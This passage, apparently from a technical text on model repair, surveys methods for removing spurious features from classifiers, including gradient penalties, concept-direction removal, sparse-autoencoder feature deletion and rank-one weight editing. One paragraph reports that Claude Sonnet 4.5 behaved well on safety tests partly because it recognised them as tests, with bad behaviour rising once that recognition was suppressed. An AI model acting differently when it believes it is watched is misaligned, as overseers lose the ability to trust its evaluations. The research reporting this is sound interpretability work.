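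3. The user corrects the label if the prediction is wrong. If the prediction is right but the explanation is not, the user marks the parts that the model wrongly treated as relevant.
4. For each marked part, the program makes several copies of the example with the same label. In each copy it randomises the part, changes it to another value, or takes the value from another example of the same class.
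5. It adds the example and the copies to the training data, retrains the model and starts again, until the user is satisfied or has run out of time.

In the invented example, a user who marks the tag on a horse picture produces a copy labelled "horse" without the tag. The model that relies on the tag gives this copy a probability of only 26.9%, so its loss there is 1.31, against 0.049 for the other model. The labels can now tell the two apart. (Taking the value from the same class would achieve nothing here, because every training horse has the tag.)

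Teso and Kersting tried the copies on pictures of clothing with the same kind of grey squares. Test accuracy rose from 48% to 82% with one altered copy of each training picture and to 86% with five, about the same as the 85% with the gradient penalty. The user was a program that marked every square perfectly.

A second task showed that the model must also be able to express the correct rule. Two rules about coloured pixels fitted all the labels equally well, and the corrections pointed to one of them. The corrections had little effect on a classifier that tends to spread its weight over many features, but they clearly steered one that favours a few.

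### Diseased leaves and their background

*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) dealt with a fault that nobody had planted. The researchers trained networks to recognise a fungal disease in discs cut from sugar-beet leaves and laid on agar, a nutrient jelly. One network used hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than a colour photograph, and reached 99% accuracy. The researchers found this suspiciously high, since some infected leaves had no visible spots. Heat maps showed that the network identified infected samples by the agar, which reflected light differently under infected leaves.

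A biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason, so the researchers marked everything outside the leaf. They retrained the network from its starting weights, applying the penalty to its last image-processing layer instead of to individual pixels. Accuracy fell to 95%, and the heat maps now highlighted the leaf, often the disease spots.

The lower score was not necessarily a loss, because the agar also revealed the answer in the test images. Schramowski and colleagues removed this clue by replacing the background of those images with a uniform value. When they used the average of the background, the original network scored 81% and the repaired one 87%. When they used the average of the whole image, the original scored 50%, no better than guessing, and the repaired one 82%. This is good evidence that the repair changed the network's behaviour and not just its heat maps. The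 repaired network still lost 8 to 13 points, perhaps because it kept some reliance on the agar or because the artificial backgrounds interfered with its predictions.

The same repair failed on ordinary colour images of the leaves. The researchers tried penalties from 0.1 to 1,000, and none made the network ignore the background in every training run. They attribute this to the colour images lacking the wavelengths outside the visible range that the repaired hyperspectral network mainly relied on. Penalising the use of the background can't make a network use information that its input lacks.

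Schramowski and colleagues also tried the penalty on the photographer's tag, using horse pictures from the collection where Lapuschkin and colleagues had found it. The heat maps stopped highlighting the tag, and accuracy over five kinds of object fell from 78% to 73%.

### From one correction to many inputs

Background masks are easy to produce in bulk because the same rule applies to every leaf, but a correction to a text classifier often depends on the wording of one sentence. In *Refining Language Models with Compositional Explanations*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2021) therefore ask people to describe the faulty pattern in words, then use a program to search for it in other texts.

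In one example, a model classifies "They prove more distressing than attractive" as positive. The annotator labels "distressing" X, "than" Y and "attractive" Z, and writes that X is negative, Z is positive and the three words are adjacent in that order. The annotator also writes that the correct label is "negative" and that X should count for more. A parser turns this explanation into a logical rule. Strict matching requires the same words, while soft matching also accepts similar ones, which lets the rule apply to "Self-flagellation is more depressing than entertaining". Retraining then uses the corrected label and pushes the attribution score of X towards 1. If an annotator wants a word to count for less, retraining pushes its score towards 0. An annotator can also correct how much one phrase changes the importance of another.

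Yao and colleagues used this to adapt hate-speech detectors to posts from a different social network. In 80 minutes, annotators examined 212 posts and wrote 34 explanations. Strict matching extended these explanations to 329 posts, and the labels attached to them were right for 75% of the posts. Soft matching extended them to 370 posts, with 69% of the labels right. The rules generalized much better for film reviews, where 29 explanations written in 15 minutes matched 1,737 sentences, with 92% of the labels right.

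The corrections raised one detector's F1 score on the new posts from 0.314 to 0.461. Plain fine-tuning on ordinary labels that took the same time to annotate reached 0.407. Much of the gain came from the extra labels, since corrected attributions alone raised the score only to 0.375. Yao and colleagues also measured bias. For each group, they took the difference between the false-alarm rate on sentences mentioning that group and the overall rate, then added up the differences. The corrections reduced this total from 124.3 to 15.3. In a detector built on another language model, corrected attributions alone reduced it from 61.6 to 15.9, but it rose to 97.8 when the researchers added the labels. The explanations were the same for both models, so the researchers could not have predicted this side effect on fairness from them.

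### Better explanations, same behaviour

The main objection to these penalties is that a model can satisfy them and still use the spurious feature. In the invented horse example, the tag had a single weight $w_2$, so a penalty on any picture protected all the others. A network is more flexible. It could compute, for instance,

$$s=x_1+3x_2-x_2^3$$

This gives the same four probabilities as the model that relies on the tag, including 73.1% for a car with a tag. But its gradient with respect to the tag is $3-3x_2^2$, which is zero whether the tag is present ($x_2=1$) or absent ($x_2=-1$), so the penalty is zero too. The penalty measures only the response to slight changes, and adding or removing a tag is a large change.

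*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) proves a general result of this kind for a simplified statistical model. Even if the gradient is zero at every training point, the output can still vary with the irrelevant feature elsewhere. This variation is small only if the whole function is very smooth, and forcing a model to be smooth also limits how it can use valid features.

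Whether real networks behave like this has to be tested. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) compared six methods on images of digits and clothing with grey squares, and on photographs of skin lesions, where coloured patches often appear next to harmless lesions. They excluded photographs with patches from the skin test set. For each method, they measured accuracy and how much of the spurious region three kinds of heat map highlighted. The table shows results for four of the methods.

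| Training | Accuracy, clothing | Accuracy, skin | Patch area highlighted: input gradients | Patch area highlighted: Grad-CAM | Patch area highlighted: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.3% | 88.4% | 33.2% | 35.2% | 63.6% |
| Penalty on input gradients | 89.4% | 88.1% | 16.6% | 27.4% | 58.9% |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | 78.6% | 88.4% | 11.9% | 0.9% | 34.7% |
| Reward for relying on the right region | 58.2% | 87.7% | 31.1% | 22.0% | 60.9% |
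| Altered copies | 87.7% | 87.5% | 32.7% | 36.6% | 61.5% |

Grad-CAM computes a heat map from a network's later layers, and LIME computes one by hiding pieces of the picture. On the clothing images, where a network that had never seen the squares scored 89.1%, the gradient penalty removed essentially all the damage. On the skin images, penalising the Grad-CAM map cut its highlighted patch area from 35.2% to 0.9%, but LIME still highlighted 34.7% of the patch area and accuracy did not change. Each penalty worked best on the kind of heat map used in training, so a developer who checks the repair with that same kind will overestimate how well it worked.

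The skin result is weaker evidence against the penalties than it looks. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that the photographs contain other spurious features, which would keep accuracy low even if the model no longer relied on the patches. After one repair, the heat maps highlighted dark corners. A test set without patches also can't show how a patch affects a prediction. Pasting a patch onto a photograph of a cancer would test that directly. Heat maps can also understate a repair's success. On the digits, the gradient penalty fully restored accuracy, yet LIME still highlighted 32.1% of the squares.

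CDEP, one of the other methods, failed a more basic check because its accuracy gain depended little on which region the researchers marked. It raised accuracy on the digits by 18.2 points when they marked the squares and by 17.8 points when they marked an arbitrary region instead.

People believe explanations that look right, so a repair that corrects only the explanation would lead them to trust a model that still uses the wrong reasons. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students the same series of predictions with different explanations. When the highlighted pixels came to match the correct rule, 65% of the students thought the system had learned it, compared with 12% when the pixels did not.

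### Changing the marked part, or teaching the right one

Heo and colleagues propose to train the model on altered inputs instead of relying on gradients alone. For each example, training minimises

$$\ell(f(x),y)+\alpha\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty\le\kappa}\ell\big(f(x+\epsilon\odot m),y\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary loss, $f(x)$ the model's output, $y$ the right answer, and $m$ the person's marks. The change $\epsilon$ can alter each marked part by up to $\kappa$, and $\alpha$ sets how much the altered inputs count. The model must give the right answer even under the worst change to the marked parts. In the horse example, a $\kappa$ of 2 is enough to remove a tag entirely, which exposes the function that escaped the gradient penalty. CAIPI's altered copies apply the same principle, but use a few random changes instead of searching for the worst one.

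This approach works poorly when there are many irrelevant parts. Heo and colleagues analyse a case in which $D$ irrelevant features each equal the right answer during training, while one valid feature differs from it by an error with variance $1/K$. Training on random changes gives the valid feature a weight of $K/(K+D)$. If $K$ is 10, the weight is 0.5 with 10 irrelevant features but only 0.1 with 90, and a picture can easily have more irrelevant pixels than that. Combining altered inputs with the gradient penalty gave the best results, reducing errors by 20% to 90% compared with the best earlier method.

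Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, reject the joint loss. They argue that feature attributions don't reliably show what a model uses, and that the two parts of the loss can pull the weights in opposite directions. In their method, people mark a region that is sufficient for the right answer, such as the beak in pictures of two nearly identical bird species. Training then alternates between ordinary training on labels and a second step, in which the network processes the picture once in full and once with everything outside the marked region blacked out. During this second step, an extra layer learns to transform the activations for the full picture so that they resemble those for the marked region, while the rest of the network stays fixed.

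After training on 60 bird pictures with coloured squares that revealed the species, this method scored 87.8% on pictures without squares, compared with 69.8% for ordinary training and 73.3% for the gradient penalty. But ordinary training did no better when the training pictures had no squares, scoring 68.4%, so the squares had hardly hurt its accuracy. The result mainly shows that marking the beak helps a network learn from few pictures.

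A task with drawings of foxes and cats is a better test of repair, because the planted squares lowered accuracy. With 1,000 training pictures, accuracy fell from 83.7% to 60.1% under ordinary training and from 90.3% to 72.8% under the new method, so the method helped but did not remove the shortcut. Tao and Shokri acknowledge that they cannot force a model to use only the right reasons. They also trained their networks from scratch, and the networks were very small, with two or three image-processing layers.

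An experiment by Friedrich and colleagues is closer to the situation of a developer with a faulty model. They trained networks on the grey squares without corrections for 50 passes through the data, then switched the corrections on. Four of the six methods, including the gradient penalty and the altered copies, still recovered the lost accuracy.

### The cost of corrections

The number of marked examples needed varies widely with the method. In a task with small coloured images, Ross and colleagues had to mark about 1,000, or 5% of the data, to make a network switch rules. Fifty were enough when every training step included some of them. Friedrich and colleagues found that the gradient penalty needed a few dozen marked pictures, while altered copies needed considerably more. Careless marking also reduced the benefit of the copies more. When the marks covered only half of each square on the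 digits, the penalty still gained 19.6 points, nearly as much as with complete marks, but the gain from copies fell from 20 points to 6.7 because half of the square remained in every copy.

Each correction takes longer to make than a label. Yao and colleagues' annotators needed 12 seconds to label a post, 5 to inspect the heat map and another 25 to write an explanation. Tao and Shokri price marking a region at 3.6 cents and a label at 1.2 cents, but argue that the smaller training set makes up for the extra cost.

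The strength of the penalty is hard to choose because the usual method, picking the value with the best accuracy on held-out data, fails when those data contain the same spurious feature. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms of the loss are about equal. An error of a factor of ten does little harm, but a much stronger penalty outweighs the labels, and the model then predicts no better than chance. Schramowski and colleagues chose the strength by looking at the heat maps, so the heat maps are no longer an independent check on the result.

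An expert cannot mark some faults, such as a blur, on an input. Marking is also hard when a single pixel or one number in a word's internal representation means nothing to the expert. For such cases, Ross and colleagues suggest training a series of models, each penalized for using whatever the previous ones relied on most, and letting an expert choose among them. On the digits with grey squares, the second model ignored the squares, but some later ones used them again.

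The asthma fault is easy to mark, but a gradient penalty has the same drawbacks as deleting the attribute. It can only reduce the influence of asthma towards zero, and the model can still use wheezing instead unless someone marks that too.

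## Can the faulty feature be removed from inside the model?

An expert can sort photographs into blurred and sharp ones, even though they can't draw a boundary around the blur. These two sets are enough to look for blur in the network's activations. If blur corresponds to a direction in those activations, a developer can remove that direction while the network runs, often without retraining.

### Removing a direction

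Suppose one layer of a horse classifier produces 512 activations for each picture, so each picture is a point in a 512-dimensional space. If pictures with the photographer's tag lie further along some direction than pictures without it, that direction is a concept direction for the tag. We can find it by averaging the activations of each set and subtracting one average from the other, or by training a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart and using its weights. Let $v$ be this direction, scaled to length 1.

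For a picture with activations $h$, the product $h\cdot v$ measures how far the picture lies along the direction. The repair subtracts exactly that much:

$$h'=h-(h\cdot v)\,v$$

Now $h'\cdot v$ is zero for every picture, so the later layers can't use this direction to tell whether the tag is present.

The subtraction also weakens any other concept whose direction overlaps with $v$. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) give the example of a classifier that recognises horses by the hurdles in the background. Hurdles are often striped, so removing "hurdle" may also damage "stripes", which the classifier needs to tell zebras from horses.

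An invented two-dimensional example shows how much removing one direction can weaken another concept. The hurdle direction is $v=(1,\,0)$ and the stripe direction is $u=(0.5,\,0.866)$. The cosine of the angle between them is 0.5, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. A zebra with stripes of strength 4 and no hurdle has activations $4u=(2,\,3.46)$. Removing the component along $v$ leaves $(0,\,3.46)$, which has strength $3.46\times0.866=3$ along $u$. The stripe strength has fallen by a quarter, although there was no hurdle in the picture. In general, a concept whose direction has cosine $c$ with $v$ keeps a share of $1-c^2$ of its strength along its own direction. That share is 99% if $c$ is 0.1, 75% if it is 0.5, and 19% if it is 0.9.

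If only a linear score $w\cdot h$ follows the edit, the developer can also calculate the effect on the output in advance, because the score changes by $-(h\cdot v)(w\cdot v)$. This is almost as predictable as editing the asthma term in the additive model. If several non-linear layers follow, the developer still knows exactly how the activations will change, but has to run the network to see how its answers change.

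Finding the right $v$ is harder than removing it. Bareeva and colleagues made pairs of pictures that differed only in an added object, and measured how the activations changed. In a network that classifies cartoon birds, a direction based on the difference between the sets with and without the object had an average cosine of 0.82 with the real change. The weights of a linear classifier, the more traditional choice, averaged only 0.10, because training chooses them to separate the two sets, not to describe how they differ. By the formula above, removing a direction with a cosine of 0.10 would leave 99% of the object's strength in place and delete something else.

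### Class Artifact Compensation

In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) turned this operation into Class Artifact Compensation, a method for repairing image classifiers. It starts from the same clustering of heat maps that exposed the photographer's tag. A person decides which clusters show a spurious feature, and the pictures in those clusters become the examples for finding $v$. The method then continues in one of two ways.

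The projective version removes the feature with an extra layer and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. The layer sets each picture's position along $v$ to the average for pictures without the feature, rather than to zero. Pictures without the feature then hardly change, provided they all lie close to that average. This also requires every other concept to be at right angles to $v$, which Anders and colleagues call a strong assumption.

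The augmentative version instead adds the spurious feature to examples of every class and trains the network further, so that the feature no longer helps to predict the class. In a test with handwritten digits, the researchers coloured 20% of the pictures of one digit. The networks scored about 99% on test pictures with the same pattern of colouring, but some fell to about 10% when every test picture was coloured. Further training with coloured examples of all ten digits brought every network back close to 99%.

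The results were more mixed on photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, where the spurious features were natural. The researchers pasted each feature into the training pictures and compared the repair with ordinary fine-tuning. The repair clearly helped with Chinese characters printed across pictures of cartons. It also helped with a jigsaw pattern. Accuracy on pictures with the pattern collapsed under ordinary fine-tuning but recovered to about 50% with the repair. The repair made little difference for a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks, because the network had barely reacted to the watermark before the repair.

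They also tried adding a direction $v$ to the activations instead of pasting patterns into the pictures. The repaired networks did as well as ordinarily fine-tuned ones on unaltered pictures, and far better when the researchers added $v$ to every test picture's activations. But because the test used the same $v$ as the repair, a network could pass it even if $v$ had little to do with the feature. Heat maps, a separate check, showed less reliance on the intended feature in three of the four cases examined. The exception was a coloured pattern on ocarinas, probably because $v$ had failed to capture it. The best layer for the repair was the input itself for the jigsaw pattern, but a deep layer for the mannequin heads that appeared with stoles.

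*Reveal to Revise* (2023) later made the method part of a loop. Developers find a weakness, label the affected examples, correct the model and test it on inputs with the feature added, and they repeat these steps until they find no further weakness. They can correct the model with Class Artifact Compensation or a penalty on wrong reasons. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) adds a step that uses the direction $v$ as a probe for labelling mistakes. Examples that people labelled as clean but that lie far along $v$ may contain the feature, so the procedure corrects their labels and recomputes $v$. Relabelling helps because each missed example in the "clean" set makes the direction slightly worse.

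### What constant removal damages

Bareeva and colleagues measured the side effects of the projective version on photographs of skin lesions. They removed the directions for sticking plasters, skin markers and light reflections, which were correlated with particular diagnoses in the data. They then tested three kinds of network on photographs without any of these features, where an ideal repair would change nothing. In a second test, they added a reflection to every photograph.

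They also tried a remedy they call reactive correction. The network first processes the picture normally, and the method removes the feature only if a condition is met. The condition can be that the network predicted a diagnosis associated with the feature, that a detector found the feature in the picture, or that both are true.

| When the directions are removed | ResNet18, no feature | VGG16, no feature | EfficientNet, no feature | ResNet18, reflection added | VGG16, reflection added | EfficientNet, reflection added |
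|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 83.3% | 79.5% | 85.3% | 50.1% | 20.1% | 57.9% |
| Always | 61.0% | 63.8% | 51.5% | 45.1% | 56.8% | 51.7% |
| Associated diagnosis predicted | 83.3% | 78.2% | 78.6% | 59.5% | 47.7% | 65.7% |
| Feature detected | 83.0% | 79.2% | 83.5% | 46.2% | 27.6% | 59.8% |
| Both | 83.0% | 79.2% | 84.4% | 50.3% | 27.4% | 63.0% |

Constant removal lowered accuracy by 16 to 34 points on photographs that needed no repair. The drop in accuracy understates the damage to EfficientNet, whose F1 score fell from 0.82 to 0.085, about what a network would get by giving every patient the most common diagnosis. Clean photographs also varied a good deal along the supposed reflection direction. Those with pale skin or white patches lay especially far along it, and a dermatologist might well want the network to detect white patches.

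Reactive correction restored most of the lost accuracy, but it often repaired less than constant removal did, partly because the detectors missed some cases. When removal depended on detecting the feature, accuracy on photographs with a reflection rose by 7.5 points in one network and 1.9 in another, and fell by 3.9 in the third. When it depended on the predicted diagnosis, accuracy on these photographs rose by 8 to 28 points, but EfficientNet lost almost 7 points on clean photographs. For VGG16, constant removal still worked best on reflections. A developer therefore has to estimate how common the feature will be in use before choosing a condition for removing it.

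A test with the cartoon birds shows that a repair can score well and still be bad. The researchers put a green box into a third of the training pictures of one species and labelled those pictures as the other species. The resulting ResNet18 was right on 98.8% of pictures without a box and 12.1% of pictures with one. Removing the direction from every picture raised accuracy with a box to 100% but lowered accuracy without one to 40.1%. A network that always predicts the first species would get the same scores, because all the test pictures with a box showed that species. Removing the direction only when a detector found a box gave 97.6% without a box and 97.0% with one, but the network would presumably still give the wrong answer for a bird of the second species next to a box. In the other two kinds of network, removal did not help with the box at all.

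### Judging features one at a time

All these methods need someone to suspect a feature first and collect examples of it. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, reverse the order with a method called SHIFT, in which a person looks through the features a classifier uses and deletes the ones that have nothing to do with the task. The features come from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite the activations as

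$$h=b+\sum_i f_i\,v_i+\varepsilon$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction and $f_i$ is how active that feature is on the current input. There are 64 times as many features as activations, but for any one input most of the $f_i$ are zero. The constant $b$ is the same for all inputs, and the error $\varepsilon$ is whatever the features fail to reproduce, here 1% to 15% of the variance. The procedure is:

1. Train a classifier on top of a language model, and decompose the activations at many points in the model with sparse autoencoders.
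2. Estimate how much the classifier's result $m$ would change if each feature were zero. The simplest estimate is $-f_i\,\partial m/\partial f_i$. Marks and colleagues average the gradient over ten points between zero and the actual value, which is more accurate. The features with the largest effects form the circuit.
3. Have a person inspect each feature in the circuit, by reading texts on which it is most active and seeing which words it makes more or less likely. The person judges whether the feature is relevant to the task.
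4. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
5. If necessary, train the classifier a little more on the same data.

Marks and colleagues tried this on short professional biographies, using Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The classifier had to tell professors from nurses, but every professor in its training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so it could predict the labels from either profession or gender. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

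The circuit contained 67 features. The researchers deleted the 55 they judged irrelevant, such as those that promote words associated with women. The table gives the classifier's accuracy for profession, how often its answers match gender (ideally 50%, as with guessing), and its accuracy for profession in the worst of the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
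| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 neurons deleted, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features deleted, chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT, 55 features judged by a person | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

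The concept bottleneck is an earlier method in which the classifier's only input is how closely a text matches a list of named concepts. For the next two rows, the researchers chose neurons or features by their effect on gender predictions in the balanced data, information that SHIFT lacks. People's judgement did as well as this method on average and better for the worst group. Marks and colleagues also planned to have people judge single neurons, but gave up because essentially none were interpretable.

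The classifier did not pick up gender again during the further training, although the training used the same one-sided biographies and some remaining clue could have let it do so. By contrast, the refitted model in the asthma example began relying on wheezing.

### How much the autoencoders contributed

The success may be due more to the task than to the method. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* points out that gender in these biographies is indicated mostly by a few words, such as "she" and "Mr". Ten of the 55 deleted features came from the model's first stage, which does little more than look up each word. Deleting only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy, close to the 88.5% from deleting all 55. Deleting the other 45 gave 84% overall, but only 58.5% in the worst group.

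A still simpler repair was to delete pronouns and gendered titles from the training biographies and train a new classifier on an early layer. The classifier reached 93.7% accuracy, with 89.2% in the worst group, so it matched SHIFT without an autoencoder. When trained on the later layer that Marks and colleagues had used, it reached only 86.5%. A commenter who accepted the criticism pointed out that someone has to know about the problem before deleting words, whereas SHIFT can reveal a spurious feature that nobody has noticed. The commenter also worried that SHIFT might work only where deleting words would work too.

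Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, tested the approach more widely. They replaced the person with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and added product reviews in which the rating went with the type of product. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the deletion achieves:

$$S=\frac{A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{balanced}}-A_{\text{before}}}$$

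$A_{\text{balanced}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on the intended concept without the spurious association. For the original SHIFT experiment before further training, the ratio is $(88.5-61.9)/(93.0-61.9)$, or 86%.

The scores depended heavily on the autoencoder. Two newer designs clearly beat the standard one, and the best results came from autoencoders that used between 20 and 100 active features per word fragment. Karvonen and colleagues also measured side effects by deleting the features most important to one category of text and checking whether detectors for related categories got worse. The newer designs did better on this test too. But it is still unclear how many features to delete, because nobody knows how many features a concept should have, and larger models needed more deletions before the differences showed. Two developers who start from the same explanation could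 therefore make quite different repairs, depending on which autoencoder they use and how many features they delete.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders but came to doubt their practical value. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported tests of probes that detect harmful intent in requests, including requests disguised by tricks that had not appeared in training. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect. A probe limited to a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data, and one with about 20 features fitted it but did worse than the linear probe on the new tricks. A linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse than one on the activations themselves. This suggests that part of the relevant information was in the reconstruction error $\varepsilon$, so a person who looks only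 at features would miss that part, and deleting features would not remove it.

The team found autoencoders fairly helpful for noticing spurious features in its own data, where the harmful and harmless requests came from different sources and differed in trivial ways, such as ending in a bracket. Even this advantage may be small, since *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results in identifying spurious correlations with simpler methods.

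By late 2025 the team's essay *a pragmatic vision for interpretability* recommended autoencoders for discovering unexpected things in a model, but advised researchers who already knew what they were looking for to build a dataset for it. Its main example is a test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved perfectly on existing safety tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this recognition, the rate of bad behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. Autoencoder features did not work better than the simple direction. Nanda (2025) uses the same case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue that researchers should measure their methods on concrete tasks.

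For repair, this evidence favours using autoencoders to find a candidate feature, then collecting examples with and without that feature and computing a direction from them. The direction is easier to describe than a list of 55 deleted features, and anyone with the examples can check it.

### Correcting answers without naming the feature

Sometimes the developer knows that answers depend on something irrelevant but can't find or isolate it inside the model. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) propose a way to correct answers to yes-or-no questions without removing any feature. They tested it on a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, using hospital discharge notes to determine whether the patient had each of 16 diseases. When they changed only the patient's stated gender, which is irrelevant to these diagnoses, the answer changed in 9.7% of notes for gout and 53.5% for hypertension.

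The method uses each layer's activations to read off which answer the model would favour if it had to answer at that layer. The margin $m$ is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". The method compares $m_e$, the margin at an early layer where the preference first becomes clear, with $m_l$, the margin at the last layer. If the preference has grown by more than a threshold $\tau$, the method strengthens it. If an early "yes" has hardly grown, the method pushes against it, because wrong answers of this kind tended to show little growth. Otherwise it leaves the answer unchanged. The push is proportional to $m_e$ and changes the final margin by $2\alpha m_e$ in one direction or the other.

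| Early margin | Last margin | Treatment | Change in margin (invented cases, $\alpha=\tau=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.0 | Strengthen "yes" | +1.0 |
| 2.0 | 2.2 | Oppose "yes" | -2.0 |
| -1.0 | -3.0 | Strengthen "no" | -1.0 |
| -2.0 | -2.2 | Leave | 0 |
| -1.0 | 2.0 | Leave | 0 |

Strengthening a preference can correct an error because the answer the model finally writes sometimes differs from the one its layers favour.

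Trajectory-Guided Steering fixed 17.7% of the model's errors and made 1.3% of its correct answers wrong. Because correct answers were far more common, it fixed roughly 400 errors and introduced roughly 200. Telling the model instead to rely on clinical findings alone introduced 126 more errors than it fixed, and asking it to reason step by step introduced 6,206 more than it fixed. Two methods that add a direction to the activations fixed 3 and 19 more errors than they introduced, on a subset of the notes where Trajectory-Guided Steering fixed 146 more.

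The share of answers that changed with the patient's gender fell from 25.1% to 21.5% overall, and from 53.5% to 38.0% for hypertension. It rose by more than three percentage points for two diseases, hypertriglyceridemia and venous insufficiency. Sakib and colleagues also checked whether the method acts on gender or just flips answers that are easy to flip. The method fixed 19.8% of errors that disappeared when the gender changed, against 4.9% of errors that remained. A uniform push towards the right answer fixed both kinds about equally often, so ease of flipping does not explain the difference.

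The improvement is modest, and most of the dependence on gender remains. The repair is also hard to explain to a doctor. A developer can state the rule exactly, but it contains nothing about gender or medicine, so the developer cannot use it to explain why one patient's answer changed while a similar patient's did not. The researchers had to choose $\alpha$ to suit each model and dataset, and they tested only models with seven or eight billion weights. The method makes most sense as a stopgap for a fault that nobody has isolated.

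### When removal is clean

Removing a feature works well if the feature has its own direction, that direction represents nothing else, and the model doesn't need the feature for anything legitimate. A developer can check much of this beforehand. For example, Bareeva and colleagues calculated the cosines between each spurious feature's direction and the average direction of each diagnosis. The cosines were not zero, a sign that removal would affect clean photographs. Looking at clean examples that lie far along the direction is just as informative, because it would have revealed the white patches.

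A feature can also be spread over several directions, so removing one leaves the others, and the model may still contain a feature it no longer shows. Removing more directions does more damage. When Bareeva and colleagues applied constant removal to ten background objects in bird classifiers, accuracy on clean pictures fell from around 90% to between 4% and 11%. Further training can repair some of the harm, as it did for SHIFT. Developers can also keep a direction out during fine-tuning so that the model doesn't learn to depend on it.

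Whether the model needs the feature depends on the task and cannot be determined by measuring the activations. Stripes are good evidence that an animal is a zebra, even though they are a bad reason to classify it as a horse. Words such as "excellent" are usually good evidence of a reviewer's opinion, which is why erasing their directions did so much harm to Ravuru and Srivastava's film-review model. A pneumonia network also needs its asthma feature, but the feature should lead to a different prediction.

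## Can a wrong rule be rewritten in the weights?

Suppose a pneumonia network contains a feature for asthma, and later weights use it to lower the predicted risk. A developer who wants to keep the feature but reverse its effect has to change those weights. Further training would change them, but with little control over what else changes. Rank-one editing calculates a change to one layer's weights so that a chosen input to the layer produces a new output, while the layer's other outputs change as little as possible.

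### A layer as a store of keys and values

With a layer's weights written as a matrix $W$, we can think of its input $k$ as a key, and of the output $v=Wk$ as the value that the layer stores under that key. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, assume that training has chosen $W$ to store many such pairs as accurately as possible. If the columns of $K$ are the keys and the columns of $V$ are their values, $W$ minimises the squared error $\lVert WK-V\rVert^2$ and therefore satisfies $WC=VK^\top$, where $C=KK^\top$. This matrix $C$ is the key covariance. It records how common each direction is among the keys. (Strictly, a covariance would subtract the average key first.)

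The developer wants the key $k^*$ to produce a new value $v^*$, with as little damage as possible to the stored pairs. The new weights $\hat W$ should therefore minimise the same error under the condition $\hat Wk^*=v^*$. The standard method for such problems (Lagrange multipliers) introduces one unknown vector $\Lambda$ and gives

$$\hat WC=VK^\top+\Lambda k^{*\top}$$

Subtracting the equation for the old weights leaves $(\hat W-W)C=\Lambda k^{*\top}$. Multiplying by the inverse of $C$ gives the edit, and the condition $\hat Wk^*=v^*$ then determines $\Lambda$:

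$$\hat W=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top,\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v^*-Wk^*}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*}$$

The added matrix is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row, which makes it a rank-one matrix. Meng and colleagues call their method Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. To see what the edit does to any other key $k$, we multiply the new weights by it:

$$\hat Wk=Wk+(v^*-Wk^*)\,\frac{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*}$$

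Every other value moves along the same line as the edited one, and the fraction says how far.

In an invented example, the key for asthma is $k^*=(1,0)$, and the layer outputs one number, the contribution to the risk score. The contribution for asthma is now -0.6 and the developer wants +0.3, a change of +0.9. If $C$ is the identity matrix, the fraction for the key $k=(0.6,\,0.8)$ is 0.6, so the output for that key changes by $0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.54$.

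The +0.54 is too small for an asthmatic whose record describes the illness in other words, because that patient should get the full +0.9. It is a side effect for a patient who wheezes because of a chest infection and should get no change. Within the layer, the overlap between keys determines both how well a repair generalises and how much else it changes. A clean repair is possible only if the keys of patients who need the correction lie closer to $k^*$ than the keys of patients who don't.

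The covariance protects common keys. Suppose inputs with the key $(0.6,\,0.8)$ are so frequent that $C$ is the identity plus $9kk^\top$:

| Key (invented figures) | Share of the change, $C$ the identity | Share of the change, $(0.6,\,0.8)$ very common |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,\,0)$, the edited key | 100% | 100% |
| $(0.6,\,0.8)$ | 60% | 9% |
| $(0,\,1)$ | 0% | -64% |

The common key's value now hardly changes, which is good if the key belongs to the patients with chest infections but bad if it belongs to the asthmatics. Protecting the common key also moves the value of the rare key $(0,\,1)$ in the wrong direction, by 64% of the change, even though the rare key is at right angles to the asthma key.

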